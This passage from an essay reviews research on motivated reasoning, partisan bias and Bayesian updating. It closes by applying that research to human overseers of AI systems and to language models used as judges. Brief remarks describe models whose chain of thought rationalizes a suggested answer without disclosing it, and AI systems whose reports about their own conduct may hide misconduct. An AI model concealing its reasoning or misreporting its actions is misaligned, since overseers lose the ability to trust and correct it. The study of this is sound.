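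Neither of the last two correlations is distinguishable from zero. With samples of this size, the first is compatible with values from about −.01 to .23, so there could still be a small effect like the one in the meta-analysis for political headlines. There is no sign of one for vaccine claims. Hubeny and colleagues also measured 14 other traits, including intellectual humility and actively open-minded thinking, and none was reliably related to myside bias in both studies.

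That does not mean bias is random. Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026), in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, developed a measure in which Germans judge factual claims about climate and energy or about migration and security. The correct answer sometimes suits the left and sometimes the right, and a biased person does better when it suits her side. In their second study, with 1,359 participants, bias on one subject was moderately correlated with bias on the other. Earlier research had suggested that myside bias depends mostly on the belief, but this result is some evidence that it also depends on the person. Bias was distinct from education and political knowledge, so an overseer's qualifications may be a poor guide to how biased he is.

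Another way to compare the accounts is to test how well they predict each answer a person gives. Borukhson, Lorenz-Spreen and Ragni (2022), in *When Does an Individual Accept Misinformation?*, did this for 3,794 participants, most of them from Pennycook and Rand's two studies. A model based on the lazy-reasoning account predicted answers better than one based on motivated reasoning. But the comparison was uneven, because the first model used whether each headline was true or false, and participants usually judged headlines correctly. Models that combined two theories did better than any model based on one theory, as one would expect if ability and bias both matter.

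There is strong evidence that reflection improves people's ability to tell true from false, but only weak evidence that it increases partisan bias and no good evidence that it reduces it. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, accordingly treat poor discrimination between true and false, overall readiness to answer "true" and myside bias as three separate reasons why people believe false claims. Someone who gets better at telling true from false may therefore still show as much myside bias as before.

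### What a shifted threshold leaves open

A difference in thresholds shows that people treat congenial and uncongenial claims differently, but not why. Sultan and colleagues suggest that familiarity may explain some or even all of the effect of congeniality. People probably see more news that favours their own side, and headlines they have seen before are easier to process and so feel truer. In the six studies that asked about it, familiarity made people much readier to answer "true" (1.03, interval 0.67 to 1.34) but had no credible effect on discrimination. Congeniality shifted response bias by less than a third as much.

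If familiarity is the explanation, partisans could favour their own side's headlines without wanting them to be true. Familiarity could also explain the interaction, if analytical people follow political news more closely and so recognize more headlines from their own side. Sultan and colleagues did not test this, and most of the studies they combined did not measure familiarity.

Batailler and colleagues mention another explanation, which does not involve wishes. People may use consistency with what they already believe as a clue to whether a new claim is true. They would then accept claims that suit their side more readily even if they only wanted to be accurate. *Truth sensitivity and partisan bias in responses to misinformation* (Gawronski, Ng and Luke, 2023) found that partisan bias increased with people's subjective confidence. This fits the explanation but does not establish it, because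 someone who wants to believe a claim may also feel surer of it.

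## Prior beliefs as an explanation of polarization

Someone who judges a new claim by what she already believes can be reasoning well. If a stranger tells her that the local bridge has collapsed, and she drove over it an hour ago, she is right to doubt him. Partisans usually start from different beliefs and trust different sources, so they could read the same evidence, reason well and still disagree. Better reasoners might even disagree more, without anyone wanting to reach a particular conclusion.

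### Bayes' rule and trust in a source

A prior belief is how likely a person held a claim to be before seeing the new evidence. Bayes' rule gives the probability she should hold afterwards. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

Odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

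The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours the claim.

Suppose two readers both think a claim is 50 percent likely, which is odds of 1 to 1. A source then reports that the claim is true. The first reader thinks the source is right 90 percent of the time. Her likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so her odds become 9 to 1 and her belief rises to 90 percent. The second reader thinks the source is right only 40 percent of the time. Her likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds, so her belief falls to 40 percent. The readers are now 50 points apart, even though both calculated correctly.

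Now suppose that both reason less exactly and shift the logarithm of their odds only half as far as they should. This is the same as using the square root of each likelihood ratio, 3 and about 0.82, and it leaves them at about 75 and 45 percent. The gap is then 30 points, so more exact reasoning widens it by 20 points.

If the readers had trusted the source equally, their beliefs would have moved in the same direction, however different their prior beliefs. But prior beliefs also affect trust. Suppose a source is equally likely to be good (right 90 percent of the time) or worthless (right half the time). It reports something that one reader thought 90 percent likely and another thought 10 percent likely. By Bayes' rule, the first reader should now think there is a 62 percent chance that the source is good, and the second only 26 percent. To a researcher, their ratings of the source would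 look like favouritism toward evidence that supports their beliefs, even though both readers followed the rule.

### The surveys that started the debate

The main result of *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (Kahan and colleagues, 2012) was that concern about climate change rose with numeracy among Democrats and fell with it among Republicans, according to Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres in *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication* (2023). Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) reported that people with greater science literacy were more polarized about climate change, stem cell research, the big bang and evolution. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016) adds fracking and carrying concealed handguns to these topics, and treats the pattern as support for Kahan's account of motivated reasoning.

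In the climate result, more numerate Republicans were further from the scientific consensus than less numerate ones. This is more troubling than the original motivated numeracy experiment, where numeracy did not make people worse at reading data that conflicted with their views.

However, surveys of this kind don't record how people came to their beliefs. A numerate Republican may have spent years reading sceptical articles and drawing sensible conclusions from them, or she may have spent those years looking for flaws in every article she disliked. The survey result would be the same in either case.

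### Comparing people with Bayes' rule

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, compared how people revise their beliefs with a calculated standard. American participants on Mechanical Turk rated the probability, from 0 to 100 percent, that each of 16 political statements was true. Eight statements favoured each party, and half of each set were true. One true statement was that unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under Trump, and one false statement was that only 10 cents of every dollar from the Clinton Foundation went to charitable causes.

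After each rating, participants saw the word TRUE or FALSE. In the first study, the 501 participants knew that these signals were right two-thirds of the time. They later rated every statement again, without a reminder of their first rating or the signal. Someone who began at 60 percent and saw TRUE should have moved to 75 percent, because a signal with that accuracy doubles the odds, in this case from 1.5 to 3. If she answered 80 percent, she was 5 points off.

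People with higher CRT scores came closer to the Bayesian answer. The rank correlation between CRT score and average error was −.20, so the more reflective of two randomly chosen participants was closer about 60% of the time, excluding ties. When Tappin and colleagues measured error as a ratio instead of a difference, the correlation was only −.06 and not significant. They also ran a version with hidden signals to check whether reflective people simply give steadier answers when asked twice, and the correlation did not appear in that version.

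In a second study, Tappin and colleagues told 1,004 participants only that the signals were right more often than not. After each signal, participants estimated how often the signals were right, and the researchers used each participant's estimate to calculate what her new belief should be. A participant who started at 70 percent and saw TRUE should have moved to 90 percent if she thought the signals were 80 percent accurate, but only to 74 percent if she thought they were 55 percent accurate. The correlations with CRT score were −.18 and −.07, both significant this time.

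The results on political bias are harder to interpret. In both studies, more reflective people moved further toward congenial signals, relative to uncongenial ones, than less reflective people did. This interaction was significant on both measures of error and is what Motivated System 2 reasoning predicts. Tappin and colleagues reply that, by the Bayesian standard, less reflective people tended to move too far toward uncongenial signals and not far enough toward congenial ones, while more reflective people did not favour their own side.

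Tappin and colleagues suggest that unreflective partisans only seem biased against their own party because their answers are noisier. People usually start with high ratings for congenial statements and low ratings for uncongenial ones, so a random change has more room to go against their side than with it. If that is right, the interaction is mostly an artefact, and we can learn little about politics from it. There is better evidence that reflective people update more accurately, though the effect is small.

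None of the statements concerned an issue as entrenched as gun control, and even a skilled partisan can't find much to argue with in a one-word signal from an anonymous source. We therefore can't tell from the study whether reflective people would be as fair to an article about guns. However, the study asked people about their beliefs, while most earlier experiments asked them to rate evidence. Asking about beliefs has an advantage, because people can criticize evidence and still change their minds in response to it. Tappin and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment in which Kunda showed people research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease in women. Women who drank a lot of coffee were the most critical of the research, but they still revised their estimates of their own risk substantially.

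### Party loyalty and prior beliefs

Experiments in which people rate evidence have a further problem, which Tappin, Pennycook and Rand describe in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020). Changing a study's conclusion from one that suits Democrats to one that suits Republicans also changes whether it fits what each participant already believed about the facts. Random assignment doesn't separate the effect of the conclusion's political appeal from the effect of those prior beliefs.

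The same three psychologists tried to separate the effects of party identity and prior beliefs in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (2020). In three studies using the standard design, they measured participants' prior beliefs about the facts and controlled for them statistically. Party identity still affected how people judged the evidence, but there was no sign that cognitive skill increased this effect. Skill did fairly consistently increase the effect of prior beliefs. This fits Yu and Opfer's unplanned analysis, in which numeracy strengthened the influence of prior opinions even on the skin cream problem, where no party has a position.

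If party loyalty shaped people's prior beliefs, controlling for those beliefs removes part of the influence of party, and may also remove part of the skill effect. And since nobody can measure all of a person's relevant beliefs, some of the effect still attributed to party identity may come from beliefs that the questions missed. The finding in *Rethinking the Link* is therefore good evidence that earlier experiments failed to separate the effects of prior beliefs and party identity, but weaker evidence about the size of each effect.

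### Seventeen scientific issues

Climate change may also be an unusual case. Pennycook and colleagues asked two samples of 691 and 1,018 Americans about 17 scientific topics that a separate group had judged politically divisive. They measured cognitive sophistication by combining scores on the CRT, a questionnaire on open-mindedness, and a test of whether people find meaningless sentences profound. The table shows how this measure correlated with holding the position the researchers counted as pro-science on each of five topics.

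| Topic | Democrats (samples 1 and 2) | Republicans (samples 1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming | .30, .40 | −.04, −.16 |
| Evolution | .14, .27 | .01, −.15 |
| The big bang | .20, .21 | .02, −.21 |
| Vaccines | .37, .46 | .31, .48 |
| Sexism and the wage gap | .00, .02 | .22, .32 |

The 17 topics, two parties and two samples gave 68 correlations. Forty were significantly positive, 22 were indistinguishable from zero and 6 were negative. More sophisticated Democrats and Republicans moved significantly in opposite directions on only three topics (global warming, evolution and the big bang), and only in the second sample. That sample was also less attentive, because Pennycook and colleagues departed from their original plan and kept the nearly half of participants who failed an attention check.

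Pennycook and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that people use skill to serve their political identity. That is fair if the idea means that skill makes people less accurate about unwelcome facts, but polarization can also grow when skill helps one side more than the other. On global warming in the first sample, more skilled Democrats were more likely to accept the science, while skill made no difference among Republicans. On the wage gap, the parties were reversed. In both cases, skill mainly helped the side that liked the answer, much as in the original gun control experiment.

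Beliefs about evolution and the big bang also show how easily researchers can attribute a survey difference to the wrong cause. These beliefs were more closely related to how religious people were than to their party. For evolution, the correlations with religiosity were −.45 and −.29, compared with −.28 and −.16 for party. A devout Republican who rejects evolution may be reasoning from what her church taught her, and her party may have little to do with it.

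### Information about COVID-19

The pandemic let researchers watch an issue become political. In *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States*, Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2021) surveyed people in all three countries in March 2020, and in Britain and the United States again that December. In March, more cognitively sophisticated people tended to believe fewer of 21 false claims about the virus, with correlations of −.34 in Canada, −.40 in Britain and −.46 in the United States. This held equally for liberals and conservatives.

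By December the United States was much more divided, and sophistication had become more strongly related to beliefs among strong Democrats than among strong Republicans. Its correlation with belief in false claims was −.43 for the Democrats and −.21 for the Republicans. More sophisticated Democrats also saw the virus as more dangerous (.32), while among strong Republicans there was no clear relation (−.07). Sophistication still went with fewer false beliefs in both parties, but the gap between the parties was now wider among more sophisticated people.

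Pennycook and colleagues suspected that the news people trusted might explain this. In March, trust in conservative outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart predicted false beliefs among Americans, and conservatism itself no longer did once trust in both conservative and liberal outlets was taken into account. In December, the interaction between party and skill was no longer significant for false beliefs after the same adjustment.

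That last result is weaker than it sounds. The estimate fell only from 0.11 to 0.08 (with an interval from just below zero to 0.16), so most of the interaction remained. For perceived risk, the estimate shrank from −0.17 to −0.12 and stayed significant. The adjustment was also not part of the registered plan.

The news people trusted mattered a great deal, but less so for skilled people. In the December data, the effect of trust in conservative outlets on false beliefs, calculated from the published coefficients, was about 0.46 for someone one standard deviation below average in sophistication and 0.22 for someone one standard deviation above. If skilled people drew more exact conclusions from sources they trust, as in the worked example, the effect should have been larger for them. Instead, skilled people who trusted these outlets seem to have been misled less, perhaps because they checked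 the claims against other things they knew.

### Motivated priors and motivated distrust

Defenders of motivated reasoning can reply that it may have shaped the prior beliefs themselves. For example, a woman with no initial leaning on some question might see ten reports, five on each side, from sources that are right two-thirds of the time. If she treats them all alike, she ends at 50 percent. If she treats the five she dislikes as only 60 percent accurate, she ends 81 percent confident in the side she prefers. A psychologist who then records 81 percent as her prior belief and watches her respond correctly to an eleventh report will find no bias.

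Trust raises the same difficulty. In Bayesian terms, motivated reasoning as Kahan describes it means adjusting the likelihood ratio to suit one's group. The second study in *Bayesian or biased?* took each person's own estimate of the signals' accuracy as given, so a partisan who lowered her estimate whenever a signal annoyed her, and then applied Bayes' rule to it exactly, would have scored perfectly. The first study answers Kahan better because everyone knew the true accuracy, so any special treatment of unwelcome signals should have shown up as error. But people have far more excuses for distrusting a newspaper than a signal whose accuracy an experimenter has just told them.

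Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that political identity may influence which news people choose. Someone who watches a channel because her friends do may then form her beliefs sensibly from what it broadcasts. Whether this counts as motivated reasoning is partly a matter of definition, but the cause matters to anyone who wants to change those beliefs, because better information would help a person who has had bad sources more than one who discounts whatever she doesn't want to hear.

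In his doctoral thesis, *At the Intersection of Moral Psychology and Belief Formation*, Tappin (2018) called the evidence on whether political identity biases belief "relatively undiagnostic" and considered the evidence on whether skill adds to the bias no better. The later papers improved on this evidence, but Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026) still describe the question as contested in *Mind over bias*.

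### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experiment could separate these explanations by varying people's prior beliefs, wishes and grounds for trust independently. Researchers would invent a question with no political history, such as whether a new junction design reduced accidents in a fictional town. They would randomly give each participant some initial evidence for yes or for no, to set her prior belief. They would then toss a coin to decide whether to promise her party a donation if the answer was yes or if it was no. The donation would give her a reason to want one answer without being evidence for it. Telling her which answer her party favoured would work less well, because she might reasonably treat her party's opinion as evidence.

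Everyone would then see the same track record for a source, say 15 correct answers out of 20, and estimate its reliability before and after it gave its verdict on the junction. If prior beliefs explain polarization, the initial evidence should affect these estimates, perhaps more among reflective people, and the donation should make no difference. If distrust is motivated, people should rate the source lower when its verdict would cost their party money, even with the same initial evidence and track record. Motivated System 2 reasoning predicts a larger drop among people with higher CRT scores.

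Repeating the procedure over many rounds of balanced evidence would also test the reply about motivated priors, because small distortions in each round should slowly push beliefs toward the profitable answer. Finding no effect would be less informative, because a donation is a weak motive compared with lifelong party loyalty, and the experiment would need thousands of participants to detect a modest difference between reflective and unreflective people.

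### Exact reasoning from poor inputs

Even if prior beliefs explained all of the polarization among skilled people, their conclusions could still be wrong. Suppose the source in the first example is in fact right 90 percent of the time, and makes ten independent reports on a true claim, nine of them correct. A reader who always believes the source is right only 40 percent of the time goes from 50 percent to about 4 percent if she follows Bayes' rule exactly. If she shifts her log-odds only half as far, she ends at about 16 percent. She is badly wrong either way, but she ends up further from the truth when she reasons better.

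Trusting a good source can also go wrong. If ten newspapers copy one mistaken report, a reader who counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence will become almost certain of something false.

Correct updating therefore leads to the truth only if the evidence is informative and the person judges its reliability well. An overseer who overestimates the honesty of an AI system's reports about its own conduct could update correctly on every report and still approve of misconduct. Checking a sample of the reports against what the system actually did would help him correct his estimate.

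## Experiments that change how people think, what they want or what they know

Most of the evidence so far compares more reflective people with less reflective ones, which doesn't show how one person's judgment changes when she thinks for longer. The two comparisons can even have opposite results. In an invented example, a reader with a high CRT score judges 80 percent of headlines correctly at first sight and 75 percent after thinking them over, while a reader with a low score goes from 65 to 60 percent. A survey of such readers would find that reflective people are more accurate, even though thinking longer made both readers less accurate.

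The Cultural Cognition Project presents Kahan's 2013 study as an experimental test of whether people use deliberate thinking opportunistically, to form beliefs that suit them and avoid ones that don't. But Kahan varied what participants read about the CRT and measured how reflective they were without varying it, so his study has the same limitation.

Researchers can choose at random who is made to think more, given a reason to be accurate or helped with the evidence, so that the groups are alike on average in everything else.

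### Judging the same headline twice

In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) varied how much people could think. In their main experiment, 1,012 people on Mechanical Turk judged whether 16 political headlines were accurate. Half the headlines were true. Half favoured Democrats and the other half favoured Republicans.

About 600 of the participants judged each headline twice. The first time, they had to remember a pattern of five dots and answer within seven seconds, which is about how long people take to read a headline. Remembering the dots uses up the working memory that deliberate thinking needs. The second time, they could take as long as they liked. The other participants judged each headline once, with no dots and no time limit.

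The lazy-reasoning account predicts that time to think will reduce belief in false headlines, whichever political side they favour. The motivated System 2 reasoning account predicts that time to think will increase belief in headlines that favour the reader's own side and reduce belief in those that favour the other side, whether or not they are true.

Thinking again reduced belief in false headlines but not in true ones. The published coefficients imply that it cut the odds of accepting a false headline by about a third (e^−0.38 = 0.68). Someone who accepted 25 percent of false headlines at first would accept about 19 percent after thinking again. The benefit was at least as large among another 623 people, whom Bago and colleagues had tested on headlines with no political content.

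Participants favoured their own side's headlines by about the same amount before and after thinking. The estimated change in this bias was 0.004 on the log-odds scale, with a 95 percent interval from −0.16 to 0.17. But the bias for false headlines was only about 0.21 on the same scale, so thinking could have removed most of it or nearly doubled it.

People with higher CRT scores were better at telling true from false even when they had to hurry, and their advantage grew when they had time to think. So deliberation probably explains some of the association between CRT scores and discernment. The rest is present in first impressions, perhaps because reflective people know more.

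Some participants judged each headline only once, while others gave a hasty answer and then a final one. When the headlines were uncongenial, the first group believed fewer of the false ones and more of the true ones than the second group did in its final answers. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak (p = .037), but it suggests that a hasty verdict on unwelcome news can persist after reflection. An overseer may therefore do better to think before giving any verdict.

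Unhurried people also accepted more uncongenial true headlines than hurried people did, in a comparison that Bago and colleagues had not planned.

### Instructions to use reason or emotion

Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, used instructions instead of a time limit. They ran four experiments, three on Mechanical Turk and one on Lucid, with 3,884 participants in total. One group read that logic leads to good decisions and that they should judge the headlines by reason rather than emotion, while another group read the opposite. Three experiments also had a control group that received neither instruction.

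Telling people to use emotion raised the average rating of false headlines from 1.20 to 1.32 points above the bottom of a six-point scale, an increase of about 10 percent. It had no clear effect on ratings of true headlines. But people told to use reason rated false headlines no lower than the control group did.

The control group was probably using reason already. On five-point scales, its members said they had relied on reason 1.4 points more than on emotion. Telling people to use reason widened that difference to 2.1 points, while telling them to use emotion reversed it, to −0.6. The experiments are therefore better evidence that thinking less does harm than that thinking more than usual does good.

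Martel and colleagues conclude that relying on emotion matters more than a lack of reasoning. Their data don't separate the two very well, because people told to use emotion also said they had used less reason (2.9 points, compared with 3.9 in the control group).

Motivated System 2 reasoning predicts that people told to use reason will believe congenial false headlines more than people told to use emotion will. The results showed no sign of this. However, the instructions were heavy-handed, and some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The experiment on Lucid, where fewer people followed the instructions, found no effect at all.

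### Reading data against the clock

In *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow*, Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues (2024) gave about 1,200 Swedes three tables like the one in Kahan's experiment. Half the participants had 45 seconds for each table and the rest had no time limit. Hurrying people should reduce the partisan gap if they use deliberation to defend their side, and widen it if bias comes from quick reactions.

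Participants were clearly biased in how they read tables. When a table showed that crime had fallen in places that took in refugees, people who saw themselves more as Swedes than as world citizens were 14 percentage points less likely than the others to read it correctly. When a table showed that companies with gender quotas had done worse, people who put equality before free choice in the labour market were 13 points less likely to read it correctly. The groups did equally well on a table about skin lotion.

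Time pressure made people less accurate on both political tables. The gap between the groups was slightly smaller under pressure, as Motivated System 2 reasoning predicts, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Numeracy had much the same effect in the 2023 replication by Stagnaro and colleagues.

The time pressure was mild, though. Participants could read the description of each study beforehand without a time limit, and the hurried group still took a median of 32 seconds per table, compared with 56 seconds for the others. Higher numeracy went with a smaller gap on refugees but a larger one on quotas. Each table came in only one version, so only one camp faced unwelcome data on each topic, which makes it hard to say why the topics differed.

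Pennycook and Rand co-wrote the papers on both main experiments. The Swedish team, which had no stake in the lazy-reasoning account, also found no evidence that more thinking increases bias.

### Paying people to be accurate

Paying partisans to be accurate should change little if they disagree only because they start from different beliefs, since money gives them no new information. Payment should help if they don't care enough about being right.

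In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (2023), Rathje and colleagues paid Americans to judge correctly whether political headlines were true or false. Across four experiments with 3,364 participants, payment improved accuracy and cut partisan bias by about 30 percent. When the researchers instead paid people to identify headlines that their political allies would like, accuracy fell.

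Most of the improvement came from true headlines that favoured the other party. Paid participants rated these as more accurate than unpaid participants did, by 0.47 of a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen paid participant would rate such a headline higher than a randomly chosen unpaid participant would about 63 times in 100.

These are the headlines that reflective people were hardly better at accepting in Pennycook and Rand's studies. So someone who rejects an unwelcome truth may be able to recognize it but have little reason to. The result doesn't settle the dispute between the two accounts, because payment could weaken a partisan motive or just make lazy people think. About 70 percent of the bias also remained, which could be due to prior beliefs, familiarity with one side's news, or a loyalty that the payment did not outweigh.

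### Trying harder or cheering less

Payment might also change what people say without changing what they believe. A Republican may know that unemployment fell under a Democratic president and still answer that it rose, because she loses nothing by answering wrongly and can show support for her party.

Cheering seems to be common in surveys. The blog post *The Myth of the Rational Voter* cites two experiments by Bullock, Gerber, Hill and Huber in which paying for correct answers cut partisan gaps on factual questions by about 55 and 60 percent. People mostly either know such facts or don't, so extra effort helps less than it would with a table of data. Bullock and his co-authors also point out that payment won't stop people from cheering when they don't know the answer, since they have little to gain by stopping. Some of the remaining gap may therefore also come from cheering.

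But payment can also make people try harder. Nieman Lab's *Are people more likely to accurately evaluate misinformation when the political stakes are high?* describes a 2008 study in which promising 1,200 Americans $1 per correct answer to political knowledge questions raised their accuracy by 11 percent. Cheering is a less natural explanation when a question tests general knowledge. A person who is unsure may also give the answer that suits her party because it is the easiest guess, and payment may make her search her memory properly.

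Khanna and Sood (2017) tested for cheering with the kind of data problem Kahan used. After showing people a table, they offered some of them a small payment for reporting accurately what they had learned. Without the payment, some participants gave the congenial answer even though they had worked out the uncongenial one. Participants showed little bias when they recalled the data. The payment reduced bias among some partisans but not all, so cheering is only part of the explanation.

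Cheering could produce motivated numeracy without anyone misreading a table. A numerate partisan can work out the correct answer, see that it hurts her side and choose the other one. A less numerate partisan can't do this as reliably, because she doesn't know which answer is correct.

The timing of the payment helps to separate effort from honesty. An offer made after people have read the table can make them more honest, but it can't change how carefully they first read it. In *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2023) therefore announced payment before showing participants data about mask mandates. They expected payment to reduce bias and compared people with high and low numeracy. Kahan's theory implies that payment should most help numerate people who see unwelcome data, because they have the skill to read the table but are failing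 to use it.

An overseer can also cheer for his AI system by approving of its conduct when he knows it misbehaved. More reflection will not help, because his belief is already correct. He needs a reason to report that belief, such as knowing that someone will check his verdicts.

### Data that need no calculation

Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, made the problem easier instead of changing how much time people had or what motivated them. They ran two experiments, each with about 1,000 British residents. Some participants saw a table about German towns that had adopted more generous rules on Muslim prayer rooms. In one version, support for Islamic extremism had risen in 181 of 242 such towns (75 percent) and in 87 of 104 other towns (84 percent), so the correct answer was that support rose less often in towns with the more generous rules.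 In another version, the correct answer was the reverse. Everyone answered once and then saw the same table again with some help.

In the first experiment, the help was a text that worked through the calculation and gave the percentages. Accuracy rose from 53 to 63 percent across all the problems, but bias did not reliably fall. Gustafsson and colleagues suspect that many people skipped the text.

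In the second experiment, the table itself showed the percentages beside the original numbers. The results below are for people who scored well above or well below average on a right-wing authoritarianism questionnaire, which measures support for authority, tradition and conservative values.

| Participants and correct answer | Numbers only | With percentages |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers, extremism rose (congenial) | 64% | 64% |
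| High scorers, extremism fell (uncongenial) | 31% | 62% |
| Low scorers, extremism fell (congenial) | 66% | 87% |
| Low scorers, extremism rose (uncongenial) | 47% | 74% |

The advantage of a congenial answer fell from 33 points to 2 among high scorers, and from 19 to 13 among low scorers. Most of the gain was on uncongenial data, as one would expect if people had been relying on their opinions instead of calculating. If they had calculated and then discounted the result, the percentages should have helped much less, because people could have discounted those too. This fits Glüer-Pagin and Spectre's suggestion that the problem lies in whether people calculate at all.

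However, each row of the table covers only about 43 people. No participant saw the data a second time without help, so some of the improvement may come from having another look. The question was also only about what the data showed, so a participant could read the percentages correctly and still believe that prayer rooms encourage extremism.

Simplifying data doesn't always reduce bias much. Gustafsson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Baker and colleagues (2020) made the contrast between the numbers in the table starker. More people answered correctly, but the bias shrank only slightly, perhaps because people still had to work out which numbers to compare. Dieckmann and colleagues (2017) gave people a forecast that a law allowing concealed guns would prevent between 500 and 9,000 sexual assaults. People who liked guns tended to think the high figures more likely than other people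 did, but a graph showing that the middle of the range was most likely reduced this difference substantially.

Yu and Opfer tried drawing the data as number lines. Each group of cities or patients had a line of the same length, shaded green and red to show what share of the group had each outcome. On their first problem, 56 percent of people who saw the lines answered correctly, compared with 43 percent of those who saw a table. The lines helped about as much with skin cream as with gun control, so they improved accuracy without reducing political bias in particular. But participants' politics were only loosely related to their opinions on guns in this sample, so there may have been little political bias to reduce.

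People who saw the number lines first also did better on the table afterwards, with 50 percent correct. Yu and Opfer suggest that these people may have learned something from the lines, but no group saw two tables in a row, so the improvement could have come from practice alone.

### Conversations with a language model

A clearer table helps people use facts already in front of them, while a conversation can also give them new facts. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) reported that conversations with a language model lastingly lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories.

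The result is hard to explain if people reason mainly to defend what they want to believe. A committed believer has plenty of opportunity to produce counterarguments during a conversation, and might be expected to end up more convinced. The result is easier to explain if many believers had never met a good answer to their particular reasons, or had never stopped to consider one.

A conversation with the model can't by itself separate those two explanations, because it changes several things at once. The believer hears new facts, spends time on the subject and talks to a partner that may not seem to belong to a rival camp. Researchers could separate these influences by having the model argue with some people without citing evidence, and asking others to spend the same time thinking about the theory on their own. If belief falls only when the model gives evidence, the facts caused the change.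 If it falls by the same amount in every group, time to think is enough.

Facts are a good remedy only when they are true, as the deceptive explanations in the experiment by Danry and colleagues showed.

### When extra reflection helps

Extra reflection seems to help most when someone has answered in a hurry and already knows enough to see the mistake. Most people can find something wrong with a made-up headline if they have a few more seconds. The benefit probably shrinks after that, since the instruction to use reason did not help people who judged headlines at their own pace. None of these experiments asked anyone to think about one question for hours, as Christiano imagines Hugh doing, so they are only weak evidence about reflection that long.

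People seem to need more than time to accept unwelcome truths. They accepted them more often when they were paid to be accurate or when someone had already calculated the percentages. For an overseer who may have to conclude that his AI system misbehaved, a report that states the failure rate could be more useful than extra time with the raw numbers.

These experiments do not clearly support the prediction that longer thinking makes partisans more biased, but they are a fairly weak test of it. Every headline was either true or false, and every table had one correct reading, so a clever partisan had little room to argue for the answer she preferred. She has much more room when a question is open to interpretation, such as whether an AI system that deleted a file was following its instructions or exceeding them.

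## Whether language models reason toward a preferred conclusion

Developers increasingly use language models to oversee other models by grading their answers, because language models are cheaper than people and can grade far more. Training may have left these judges with tendencies that act like a motive, even though they have no political party or friends to please.

In language models, the counterpart of reflection is chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. The model can use it to check and replace an initial answer. Researchers can ask the same model the same question with and without chain of thought, whereas no time limit can completely stop a person from thinking.

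A model's chain of thought may not show what determined its answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) report in *Catching rationalization in the act* that models may switch to an answer suggested in the prompt and then argue for it without mentioning the suggestion. A chain of thought is therefore like a person's explanation of her opinion, which may leave out how she reached it.

### Human experiments repeated on models

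Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, gave ten models the materials from four studies of political motivated reasoning published between 2013 and 2016. In those studies, a total of 8,558 participants said how much they supported various policies. The ten models included one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and Qwen.

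| Policies | What the original researchers varied |
|---|---|
| A 2007 energy law | Which parties endorsed it, and whether people expected to justify their party loyalty or their opinion |
| Fracking and carbon nanotubes | Whether people read politicized claims about the science, with or without warnings and corrections |
| Oil drilling and the DREAM Act, an immigration bill | How divided the parties were, and how strong the arguments were |
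| Tax cuts and an education bill | Party endorsements, how divided the parties were, and whether the policy affected the participant |

People had shown clear effects. For example, those who expected to justify their party loyalty agreed more with their party about the energy law. On oil drilling and the DREAM Act, people followed their party only after reading that the parties were sharply divided.

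The models did not reliably show the same pattern. Pate and colleagues compared the average answers of models and people across all conditions of each study, using a rank correlation that is 1 when both put the conditions in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Only three models answered often enough to be included in all four comparisons, and their average correlations were between 0.17 and 0.24. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.24 means that the model and the people agreed on which of two conditions produced more support 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest correlation in any study was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law, but the same model scored −0.26 on drilling and the DREAM Act.

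This is weak evidence that the models are impartial. Telling a person that she will have to justify her party loyalty affects her because she has a party, but a model without an assigned role has none. The comparison would also miss a partisan model that favoured one side equally in every condition, because it would show no human-like pattern. On fracking and nanotubes, the models supported the technologies in nearly every condition, which left little variation to compare.

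Missing answers are another problem. In 18 of the 40 pairings of a model with a study, the model failed to answer so often that its opinions could not be compared fairly, and 11 of those cases involved reasoning models. The results therefore provide less evidence about reasoning models than about the others.

Pate and colleagues also asked the five ordinary models to give their reasoning before answering. The models still did not resemble people, but in six of the seven cases that can be compared, their opinions correlated more strongly with their own ratings of the arguments for and against each policy. For GPT-4o mini, the correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.79 on drilling and the DREAM Act, and from 0.39 to 0.65 on taxes and education. The correlations for people, who were not asked to give their reasoning first, were 0.79 and 0.90.

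A judge's verdict is easier to check when it follows from the judge's assessment of the arguments, but that assessment may be wrong. The models were poor at telling the arguments that the original researchers had written to be strong from those written to be weak.

### Playing a partisan

Models behave differently when researchers assign them a persona, such as a Republican voter. Pate and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Dash and colleagues which, according to its title, found that models with assigned personas "exhibit human-like motivated reasoning". Pate and colleagues tried something similar with the fracking and nanotube study, giving models a party, an ideology, an age and other characteristics. The answers changed but still did not follow the human pattern, with all correlations below 0.24. The results may differ because the two papers used different tasks.

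*Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with a neutral persona generally did not strongly endorse political messages that used persuasion techniques. Partisan personas made the endorsements much more polarized. Models with a left-leaning persona endorsed messages less when the messages used persuasion techniques, but this drop almost disappeared with a right-leaning persona.

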